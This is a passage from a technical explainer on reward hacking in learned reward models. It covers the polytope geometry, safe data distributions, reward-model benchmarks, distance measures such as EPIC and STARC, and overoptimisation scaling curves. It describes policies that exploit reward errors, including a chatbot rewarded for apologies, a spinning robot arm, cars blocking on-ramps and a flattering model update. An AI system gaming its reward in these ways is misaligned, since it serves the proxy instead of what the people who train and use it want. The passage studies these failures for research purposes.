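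| 3 | 2 cm behind | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 4 cm behind | 4 | −4 |

Training is completely successful up to round 2. At round 3, the learned reward again rises by 2 points.

When the reward network scores a bad behaviour too high, the policy moves towards that behaviour and repeats it. If a good behaviour is scored too low, the policy avoids it and misses an opportunity. So even if the network's errors outside the training data average out to zero, the errors that shape the policy will mostly be overestimates.

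*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a language-model case in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed.

A policy can also exploit errors in behaviour it already produces, by making a rare failure common. *CriticHack* (2026) examines robot policies trained on a reward computed from images. The visual reward model was good overall at telling success from failure, which hid its weakness on attempts where the robot handled the wrong object. Optimising against the reward could raise the rates of both task success and wrong-object failures, so anyone who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement.

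*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's outputs. Collecting more data from the starting policy may not close this gap. If a reward network cannot match the true reward everywhere, the parameters that best fit the starting policy's replies are generally not the best for a later policy's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reward parameters fitted to the starting policy's replies as an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy, meaning they need not converge to the right values even with unlimited data.

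### Policies as points in a polytope

True reward can also rise and then fall when the learned reward's errors are fixed and involve only familiar behaviour. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically.

A policy's occupancy measure has one number for each state-action pair, and these numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, usually in far more than three dimensions. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state. The faces exist because a policy cannot spend a negative amount of time on any state-action pair.

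Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Optimising a reward means moving this point as far in that direction as the polytope allows.

Suppose a chatbot has one prompt and three possible replies. The occupancy measure is then the probability of each reply, and the polytope is a triangle.

| Reply | Learned reward | True reward |
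|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The policy starts by giving each reply equally often and then follows the path of steepest ascent, which raises the learned return as fast as possible for the distance travelled. The average learned reward is 6, so A is 4 above the average, B is 2 above and C is 6 below. The probabilities change in the same proportions, so for every 6 percentage points that C loses, A gains 4 and B gains 2. When C's probability reaches zero, the path is at the edge of the triangle and must turn, because the learned return can then rise only by shifting probability from B to A.

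| Stage | A | B | C | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.00 | 4.33 |
| C reaches zero | 56% | 44% | 0% | 9.11 | 6.22 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.00 | 4.00 |

C has the lowest learned reward and the lowest true reward, so both returns rise as the policy chooses C less often. The policy then shifts towards whichever of A and B has the higher learned reward, but that option has the lower true reward. The true return therefore falls, eventually below its level before training.

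Larger problems work the same way, but the polytope has more faces. Karwowski and colleagues compare two rewards by removing any part of each that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as an added constant, and then measuring the angle between their directions. If the angle is below 90° and the policy starts inside the polytope, the true return is certain to rise at first. At each face the path meets, it turns to follow that face in the direction that still raises the learned return, and after any of these turns the true return may rise or fall.

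The true reward can decline only if the angle between the true and learned rewards is larger than the angle between the learned reward and the perpendicular to the face. In the chatbot example, these angles are about 45° and 11°. As the path continues, it meets faces that are closer to perpendicular to the learned reward, so the second angle shrinks and a decline becomes more likely. A small error in the learned reward may therefore do no harm until late in training.

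Karwowski and colleagues looked for such declines in small simulated environments, including grids, a walk along a cliff edge, branching trees and randomly generated problems. They made each flawed reward by blending the true reward with another random one. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The drops tended to be larger and to come sooner when the flawed reward was further from the true one. These flawed rewards were set by formula, not learned from comparisons, so the figure is weak evidence of how often rewards learned from people would fail.

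### Stopping before the fall

The geometry leads to a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the developer does not know the true reward but is confident that its direction is within an angle $\theta$ of the learned one. If a training step makes an angle $\psi$ with the learned reward, its angle with the true reward is at most $\psi+\theta$. The step lowers the true return if its angle with the true reward is more than 90°, so it is safe for every candidate true reward as long as $\psi$ is no more than $90^\circ-\theta$.

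The developer can work out $\psi$ from how much learned return the step gains for the distance it covers. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1},\hat r)-J(\pi_i,\hat r)}{\lVert \mu_{\pi_{i+1}}-\mu_{\pi_i}\rVert} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \hat r\rVert.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the ordinary length of a vector, except that for $\hat r$ it is the length after the irrelevant parts are removed. In the chatbot example, that length is 7.48. The policy gains 7.48 points of learned return per unit of distance while it reduces its use of C, and only 1.41 once it starts replacing B with A. With $\theta=45^\circ$, the threshold is 5.29, so training stops when the use of C reaches zero, which is where the true return peaks. With $\theta=10^\circ$, the threshold is 1.30, so training continues to the end. Continuing is also correct, because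 no reward within 10° of the learned one ranks B above A.

The gain per unit of distance never increases along a path of steepest ascent. On any path with this property, the rule picks the policy with the best worst-case true return. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every decline in true return.

But it also gave up a lot of true reward, because it stops as soon as more training would lower the return for any candidate, even though most of the others would still improve. If the learned reward in the chatbot example were exactly right, stopping with $\theta=45^\circ$ would leave the return at 9.11 instead of 10. The average loss in the experiments ranged from about 10% in the random problems to 44% on the cliff. The median loss on the cliff was about 42%, but in the random problems it was only about 0.1%, so a minority of those runs accounted for nearly all of the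 loss.

The rule also depends on knowing the angle $\theta$. If the true reward is further from the learned reward than the developer assumed, the policy's performance on the true reward may fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ with an expensive but trustworthy check, such as expert judgement. Occupancy measures are another obstacle, because estimating them in large environments is resource-intensive and noisy. A chatbot's occupancy measure would need a coordinate for every possible reply to every prompt.

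### How accurate the reward would have to be

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, work out how accurately a developer would have to fit the reward to avoid these problems. They study what they call error-regret mismatch, in which a learned reward has low error on its data but the policy that maximises it has high regret.

Their central definition, which Lukas Fluri explains in a summary of the paper, is that of a safe data distribution. Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the data in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The developer sets two limits:

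- $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable error of the learned reward. The error is the average difference between the learned and true rewards over the data, as a fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest true rewards.
- $L$ is the limit on the regret of the trained policy, on a scale from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

The distribution $D$ is safe if every learned reward with an error of at most $\epsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

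The good news is that any distribution that includes every state-action pair is safe for a small enough $\epsilon$. When return is a weighted average of rewards, with weights that add up to one, it is enough that

$$\epsilon \;<\; \frac{L}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a),$$

where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the true returns of the best and worst policies, and $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest true rewards. Fluri and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$, so a cleverer proof could not relax it much.

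The last factor can make the required $\epsilon$ very small. If a task has a million state-action pairs, all equally common in the data, and the regret limit is 0.1, then $\epsilon$ must be below $0.1/\sqrt2\times10^{-6}$, or about 0.00000007, even when the ratio of the two ranges is 1, its maximum. An equal distribution is the most favourable case, because any other makes some pair rarer than one in a million. In language tasks, a single prompt has far more than a million possible replies.

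The rarest pair matters because a large error there barely changes the average. If the learned reward is wrong by the entire range of the true reward on one pair in a million, the average error rises by only 0.000001, but a policy may be able to spend all its time on that pair. Even an increase of 0.000001 is 14 times the permitted average error, which would allow an error of only 7% of the range on that pair if the reward were correct on every other. To confirm that a reward met this standard, a developer would need test data covering practically every pair.

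Fluri and colleagues' negative result starts from a fixed limit on the learned reward's average error, such as 1% of the reward range. If the state-action pairs that some bad policy visits make up less than 1% of the data, a learned reward can meet this limit and still lead to that policy. One such reward gives those pairs the highest value available and matches the true reward everywhere else. It is wrong on less than 1% of the data, and never by more than the full range, so its average error is below 1%. Under this learned reward, the bad policy earns the maximum at every step and no other policy can beat it, so the data distribution is unsafe.

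Fluri gives the example of a chatbot developer who trains the reward model to favour refusals of dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some of these styles will be very rare in the data, and the reward model could score one of them highly with almost no effect on its average error. If there are more than 100 styles, at least one must make up less than 1% of whatever data the developer collects. That is rare enough for this to happen, so no data distribution is safe in this case.

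Fluri and colleagues show that, for training without a regulariser, a distribution is safe exactly when it satisfies a particular set of linear inequalities. But the coefficients depend on the true reward, which the developer does not know. The paper also proves that similar problems persist with regularisation, including the KL penalty.

This is a worst-case analysis, as Fluri stresses. A single harmful reward function makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely a real network is to learn it. Deep learning often does much better than its worst case, and Fluri leaves open how many of the failures seen in practice arise this way. The emoji example looks contrived, because a network that has learned to penalise dangerous instructions written in dozens of styles would probably penalise them in another style too.

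The Reacher arm example is harder to dismiss because ordinary training, not deliberate design, produced a learned reward roughly like the one the construction calls for. A large overestimate within reach of the policy's random variations was also enough, even if it was not the single worst error.

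## Measuring the gap between learned and true reward

The Reacher arm learned to spin even though its learned reward ranked 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. Developers can check for such failures by testing the reward by itself, which takes minutes or hours, or by training a policy on it and examining the behaviour, which can take days.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the learned reward gives the preferred behaviour the higher score. Computing it requires only labelled comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind for chatbots, with 1,865 prompts covering factual errors, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Grading a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes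 about eight minutes, whereas training a policy on one took the team two days on 16 GPUs.

The eight-minute benchmark predicts best-of-n results well. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the replies each model chose from 16 candidates per prompt. For reinforcement learning, the team started with a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability and trained it separately with each of 17 reward models.

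| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the same lineage as the policy | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three of the same lineage, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two of the same lineage, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different language model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very poor reward models, but among the nine in the first row, an extra 19 points made no visible difference. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, left the policy at 54.5, barely above where it started. For each reward model, the team reported the policy's best checkpoint, so a reward that the policy would have hacked later in training can still look fine in these results. The original RewardBench was even more misleading. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024)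 found that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with results after reinforcement learning.

Part of the problem is that benchmark replies rarely come from the policy being trained. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on replies from a public dataset and on replies from the policy they were about to train, using a high-quality reward model to supply the correct answers. A reward model trained only on the public replies ranked 76.2% of the public pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of the policy's pairs. One trained only on the policy's replies ranked 63.0% of the public pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. A developer choosing by accuracy on the public pairs would pick the first reward model, but reward models of that kind trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

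Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model gives 1.00 to a superb reply that the policy almost never writes, and 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00 to three replies that it writes constantly. The ranking may be perfect, but reinforcement learning reinforces a reply according to how far its score lies above the others, so this policy will hardly change. Razin and colleagues capture the problem with the reward variance, which is the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own replies. They prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

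$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\,\hat r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this lower limit tenfold.

In their experiments, a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only about 60% of the policy's replies correctly. Across the reward models they compared, the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public pairs. They compared only a handful of reward models and had built one of them to be accurate but low in variance, so the negative correlation is not a general law. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

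Slow training is a separate problem from reward hacking, and high variance does not prevent hacking. When Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. Variance mainly indicates how quickly a policy will change, while accuracy on the policy's own replies is better evidence of whether that change will raise the true reward. Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's replies and nearly identical scores to another's, which may partly explain why Malik and colleagues' highest-scoring reward models improved a policy of a different lineage so little.

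### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

In control tasks, a similar check compares whole runs. An expert compares pairs of runs, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by their returns. Let $P$ be the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. Let $X_0$ count the pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ those tied only in the expert's opinion. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is

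$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

which runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If there are no ties, it is just twice the accuracy minus one. With 148 pairs and agreement on 111 of them, the accuracy is 75% and the TAC is 0.5. TAC therefore has the same blind spots as accuracy, but it needs neither a known true reward nor a trained policy.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TAC helps people who write rewards by hand. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. All eleven could see the return of every run in 15 pairs that an expert had judged, and six also saw the TAC. Policies trained on those six people's rewards reached the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.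 The difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.042$), but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors are nearly 20 percentage points.

The same paper turns TAC into a loss for training reward models. TAC itself jumps whenever a pair changes order, so gradient descent cannot use it. Soft-TAC replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1-\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1-G_2)\big)\big].$$

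Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two runs' returns under the learned reward, $y$ is 1 if the expert prefers the first run and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. Soft-TAC differs most from the usual Bradley-Terry loss when the learned reward ranks a pair wrongly by a large margin. With $\alpha=1$ and a return gap of 5 in the wrong direction, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the gap is still 99% of its maximum size, while that of Soft-TAC is less than 0.02% of its maximum.

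Soft-TAC therefore gives little weight to mislabelled pairs, and Muslimani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, label noise does not change which reward is best. But the loss also gives little weight to a correct comparison that contradicts a confident mistake by the learned reward. It could easily ignore the few clips of fast, useless spinning that would have corrected the Reacher arm's reward.

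The clearest gain came in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where Soft-TAC learned a single weight, for progress along the track. Its policies averaged 270.7 seconds for their fastest lap, against 277.7 with the Bradley-Terry loss. In Lunar Lander, Reacher and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the main differences were not statistically significant. With both losses, the policies also earned much less true reward than they could have. In Hopper, they earned about 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with the Bradley-Terry loss, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the true reward.

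### Distances between reward functions

In a simulation with a known true reward, a researcher can compare the two reward functions directly. Subtracting one from the other is a poor way to do it, because rewards that look very different can produce the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best, and neither does potential shaping. To shape a reward, give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ to

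$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the discounted sum of rewards over a run, the potential gained on entering each state cancels on leaving that state. The only potential term left is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the policy.

In a two-state version of the feeding robot, the spoon is either away from the mouth or at it. At every step the robot can stay or switch, and $\gamma=0.5$. The true reward is 1 for each step that ends at the mouth. The shaped reward adds a potential of 4 at the mouth and 0 away from it. The arrival reward is given for reaching the mouth but not for staying there.

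| Step | True | Shaped | Arrival | True and shaped, adjusted | Arrival, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Move to the mouth | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Move away | 0 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Stay at the mouth | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

The shaped reward's best policy is the correct one, to go to the mouth and stay, even though the reward deducts a point for staying at the mouth and nothing for staying away. The arrival reward differs from the true reward in only one entry, but its best policy moves the spoon in and out forever. Plain correlation with the true reward over the four steps barely distinguishes the two, at 0.60 for the shaped reward and 0.58 for the arrival reward.

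Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, devised the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to remove such superficial differences first. EPIC adjusts each reward to

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws of a state, an action and a next state. Shaping that makes $s'$ more attractive to enter makes it equally less attractive to leave, and the average over steps out of $s'$ cancels the change. The third term does the same for $s$, and the last removes any added constant. For staying at the mouth, the shaped reward becomes $-1+0.5(-2.5)-(-2.5)-0.5(-0.5)=0.5$, and the true reward becomes $1+0.5(0.5)-0.5-0.5(0.5)=0.5$.

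EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps, the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat r)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. In the example, with the four steps equally common, the shaped reward has distance 0 from the true reward. For the arrival reward, $\rho$ is 0.45 and the distance is 0.53.

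Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If policy $\pi_{\hat r}$ is best under the learned reward, its shortfall in total discounted true reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat r).$$

The factor $K$ must be large enough that the best policy for either reward takes no step more than $K$ times as often as that step appears in the coverage distribution. If one of these policies spends its time on steps that have a one-in-a-million probability under that distribution, $K$ becomes so large that the bound is useless.

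This weakness appeared in a maze task, where Gleave and colleagues constructed a reward called Mirage. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On the runs of a random policy, Mirage's measured distance from the true reward was only 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from comparisons. But policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the reward learned from comparisons. The flaw was even harder to detect on the runs of an expert policy. Mirage's measured distance rose to 0.397 only on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which got past the wall and then wandered.

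Computing EPIC at low precision took only 17 seconds in a simple task, so the main difficulty is knowing the true reward. EPIC can also require scores for impossible transitions, because the random next state $S'$ need not be reachable from $s$. In a robot task, for example, the learned reward could have to score a spoon jumping across the room, and its output there is close to meaningless. The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), instead draws next states from a model of how the environment behaves. This keeps the comparison closer to the data on which the reward was trained. Comparing rewards in environments where few transitions are possible remains a research problem, and is the subject of *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025).

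Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, go further and remove every difference that cannot affect the ranking of policies in a given environment. If an action has an even chance of spilling the food, rewards of 0 for a spill and 2 for no spill are equivalent to 1 for both, because only the average enters a policy's return. EPIC counts them as different. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances, and one member adjusts the reward to

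$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V(S')-V(s)\big],$$

where $S'$ is a next state drawn from the environment and $V$ is the value of each state under $R$ for some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Shaping lowers each value by exactly the potential, so the potentials cancel. The method then divides each adjusted reward by its overall size and measures the distance $d$ between the results.

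The main theorem covers any change of policy that the learned reward favours, however far training has gone. If $J(\pi_2,\hat r)\ge J(\pi_1,\hat r)$, then moving from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ costs at most

$$J(\pi_1,R)-J(\pi_2,R)\;\le\;U\,\Big(\max_\pi J(\pi,R)-\min_\pi J(\pi,R)\Big)\,d(R,\hat r)$$

in true return, for some constant $U$. A matching theorem guarantees that some such change costs at least a constant $L$ times the same quantity. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. EPIC has no such guarantee, because its bound grows with the size of the rewards instead of the range of returns that policies can achieve. Shaping can make the rewards as large as one likes without widening that range.

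In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance above. STARC is harder to estimate in continuous tasks. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy of itself. The distance should be 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, so the ranking was correct, but a developer could not have told from the 0.90 alone that the shaped reward was equivalent to the true one.

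### Training a policy to test the reward

The most direct test is to optimise the learned reward and score the resulting policy with the true reward. For language models, researchers usually use Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design. A large reward model stands in for the true reward and labels pairs of replies. A smaller reward model learns from those labels, and a policy trains on the smaller model. The researchers then score the policy's replies with both reward models. Razin and colleagues' experiments follow this design, with the public reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward.

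This design works only if the gold reward stays accurate on whatever the trained policy produces, which it may not. Laidlaw and colleagues chose not to train a comparison policy on their gold reward because they had found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation. Errors that the gold and learned rewards share are harder to notice. If both give padded answers higher scores, a policy that pads its answers will appear to improve. Razin and colleagues got similar results with a second gold reward, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one model explains them but doesn't rule out a bias that both gold rewards share.

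Even with a perfect true reward, a policy's score is ambiguous. A bad score may only mean that the policy trained poorly, and a good score can hide errors in the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who ranks three states A, B, C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A and appears to behave perfectly, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

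*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) proposes the stricter test of freezing the finished reward and training a new agent on it from scratch. The original agent and the reward were trained together, so the final reward may be accurate only for the behaviour the agent had reached by the end. A new agent starts with random behaviour and needs the reward to guide it through every stage of training.

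McKinney and colleagues ran the test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using 2,000 comparisons that a program labelled from the true reward. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. When the original agents trained for longer, they ran better, but the new agents ran worse. After 8 million steps, most of the recorded clips showed good running, and few showed poor or middling running. The researchers think the reward therefore overfitted to good running and gave little useful guidance to an untrained agent, though they did not test this explanation separately.

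Gleave and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their maze, with rewards learned from demonstrations instead of comparisons. The policies trained alongside two such rewards had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7.

In a grid with two rooms, the original agents stayed in the inner room, and the reward network wrongly predicted high rewards in the outer one. Some new agents went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward networks lowered these false predictions, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. The new-agent test and EPIC can also give conflicting results. In another small grid, the EPIC distance from the true reward rose late in training, yet the new agents did no worse. This can happen because EPIC gives only an upper limit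 on regret.

A developer who needs only one policy for one environment can keep the original agent and discard the learned reward. But chatbot developers often train a different policy on an existing reward model, and then the new policy's performance is what matters.

### Which rewards count as hackable

All these measures treat the gap as a matter of degree. Classifying a reward as hackable or not requires a definition, and the two main proposed definitions give different results in quite ordinary cases.

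Skalse, Howe and colleagues proposed the stricter definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A learned reward is hackable if there are two policies where switching from one to the other raises the learned return but lowers the true return. The central theorem, as Skalse and colleagues restate it in their work on STARC, is that a pair of rewards can avoid this only if both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

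Almost no pair of rewards qualifies. If two rewards have different directions, some small movement in the polytope of policies increases one and decreases the other. From a policy inside the polytope, every small movement leads to another policy, so there are always two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders.

The chatbot has three possible replies, A, B and C, with true rewards of 4, 9 and 0. If the learned rewards are 4, 8 and 0, they rank the replies correctly and are off by one point only for B. A policy that gives B 47% of the time and C otherwise has a true return of 4.23 and a learned return of 3.76. Switching to a policy that always gives A raises the learned return to 4 but lowers the true return to 4. The learned reward is therefore hackable, even though optimising it fully would lead to B, the best reply.

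Laidlaw and colleagues consider this standard too strict to be useful and define hacking relative to a reference policy. Their first condition is that the learned reward is a reasonable stand-in for the true one, meaning that the two correlate over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Hacking then occurs if a policy $\pi$ optimised for the learned reward does worse than the reference policy under the true reward:

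$$\operatorname{corr}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}(\hat r,R)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R).$$

The reward itself is hackable if at least one optimal policy for it meets the second condition. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. But a policy trained to maximise average speed used its cars to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

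For the chatbot, let the reference policy give each reply a third of the time, for a true return of 4.33.

| Learned rewards for A, B and C | Skalse, Howe and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 18, 0 | Not hackable | Not hackable |
| 4, 8, 0 | Hackable | Not hackable |
| 10, 8, 0 | Hackable | Hackable |
| −4, −9, 0 | Hackable | Not a reasonable stand-in, so the definition does not apply |

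Laidlaw and colleagues' definition matches ordinary usage better and gives them a condition from which to prove that a regulariser works. But it allows a large loss of true return before it counts a policy as hacking. With learned rewards of 10, 8 and 0, the policy isn't hacking on this definition until it gives A about 93% of the time, by which point the true return has lost all of its early gain. A poor reference policy allows an even larger loss. If the reference is a robot that moves at random, almost any trained policy does better and so doesn't count as hacking.

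### When the true reward is unknown

Outside simulations, nobody can compute how far a learned reward is from the true reward or how well the two correlate. The gold-reward design also does not help judge a particular product, because it tests how well a training method recovers the gold reward, not whether the gold reward matches what people want.

Accuracy and TAC can still be used because they need only human comparisons, and reward variance needs no labels. For a chatbot, the most informative comparisons are between replies from the policy in training, and these comparisons go out of date as the policy changes.

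Distances can still be used to compare learned rewards with one another. Gleave and colleagues suggest training several rewards with different methods or data and looking for clusters, reasoning that a result reached in many ways is more likely to be right. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, use such measures to choose which comparisons to request. They replace the true reward with other rewards that fit the comparisons so far, then measure how closely those candidates agree, by EPIC distance or by how they rank behaviours. Agreement does not rule out errors that all the rewards share.

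People can also test a policy by judging its behaviour directly. They can watch a new agent trained on the frozen reward, or compare the trained policy's replies with the reference policy's. The comparison approximates Laidlaw and colleagues' second condition. Both tests are expensive, and their reliability depends on the judges, as OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update showed.

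## How true reward rises and falls during optimisation

A developer with a flawed learned reward still has to decide how far to optimise it. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how the true reward changes during optimisation. In place of the true reward, they used a "gold" reward, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised each learned reward with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, mostly using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In their tests, adding one had much the same effect as stopping early.

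### Two fitted curves

With both methods the gold reward rose, peaked and fell, while the learned reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average reward to zero. Two simple formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

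The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises, and $b$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it.

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a-2bd$, so the peak is at $d=a/2b$, with a height of $a^2/4b$. The reward falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a-b-b\log d$, so the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, with a height of $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. The reward falls back to its starting level at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

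The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried formulas without this defect, but those alternatives fitted or extrapolated less well. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because the team chose it using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and it then accurately predicted the gold reward in a later experiment up to $n=60{,}000$.

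### How far best-of-n moves the policy

For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the KL divergence without any measurement. Replace each reply's learned reward by its rank among the reference policy's replies, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. One random reply then has a rank $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the highest of $n$ ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$. As *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows, the divergence between these two distributions is

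$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=1{,}000$ this is $6.91-1.00$, or about 5.9 nats. For $n=60{,}000$ it is 10.0, so drawing sixty times as many replies adds only about 4 nats.

The formula assumes that no two replies tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that in general it is only an upper limit. If a prompt has just two equally likely replies, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many replies the chatbot draws. The formula is accurate when the same reply is unlikely to appear twice among the $n$, as with long answers, and poor for a question like "What is the capital of France?" Published curves that use it therefore, if anything, understate how efficient best-of-n is.

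### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models did better under both methods. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep $a$ the same for all reward model sizes, while $b$ fell as the models grew. A modest fall in $b$ has a large effect on the peak because $b$ appears in an exponent. In an invented example with $a=1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from 7.4 to 20.1 nats.

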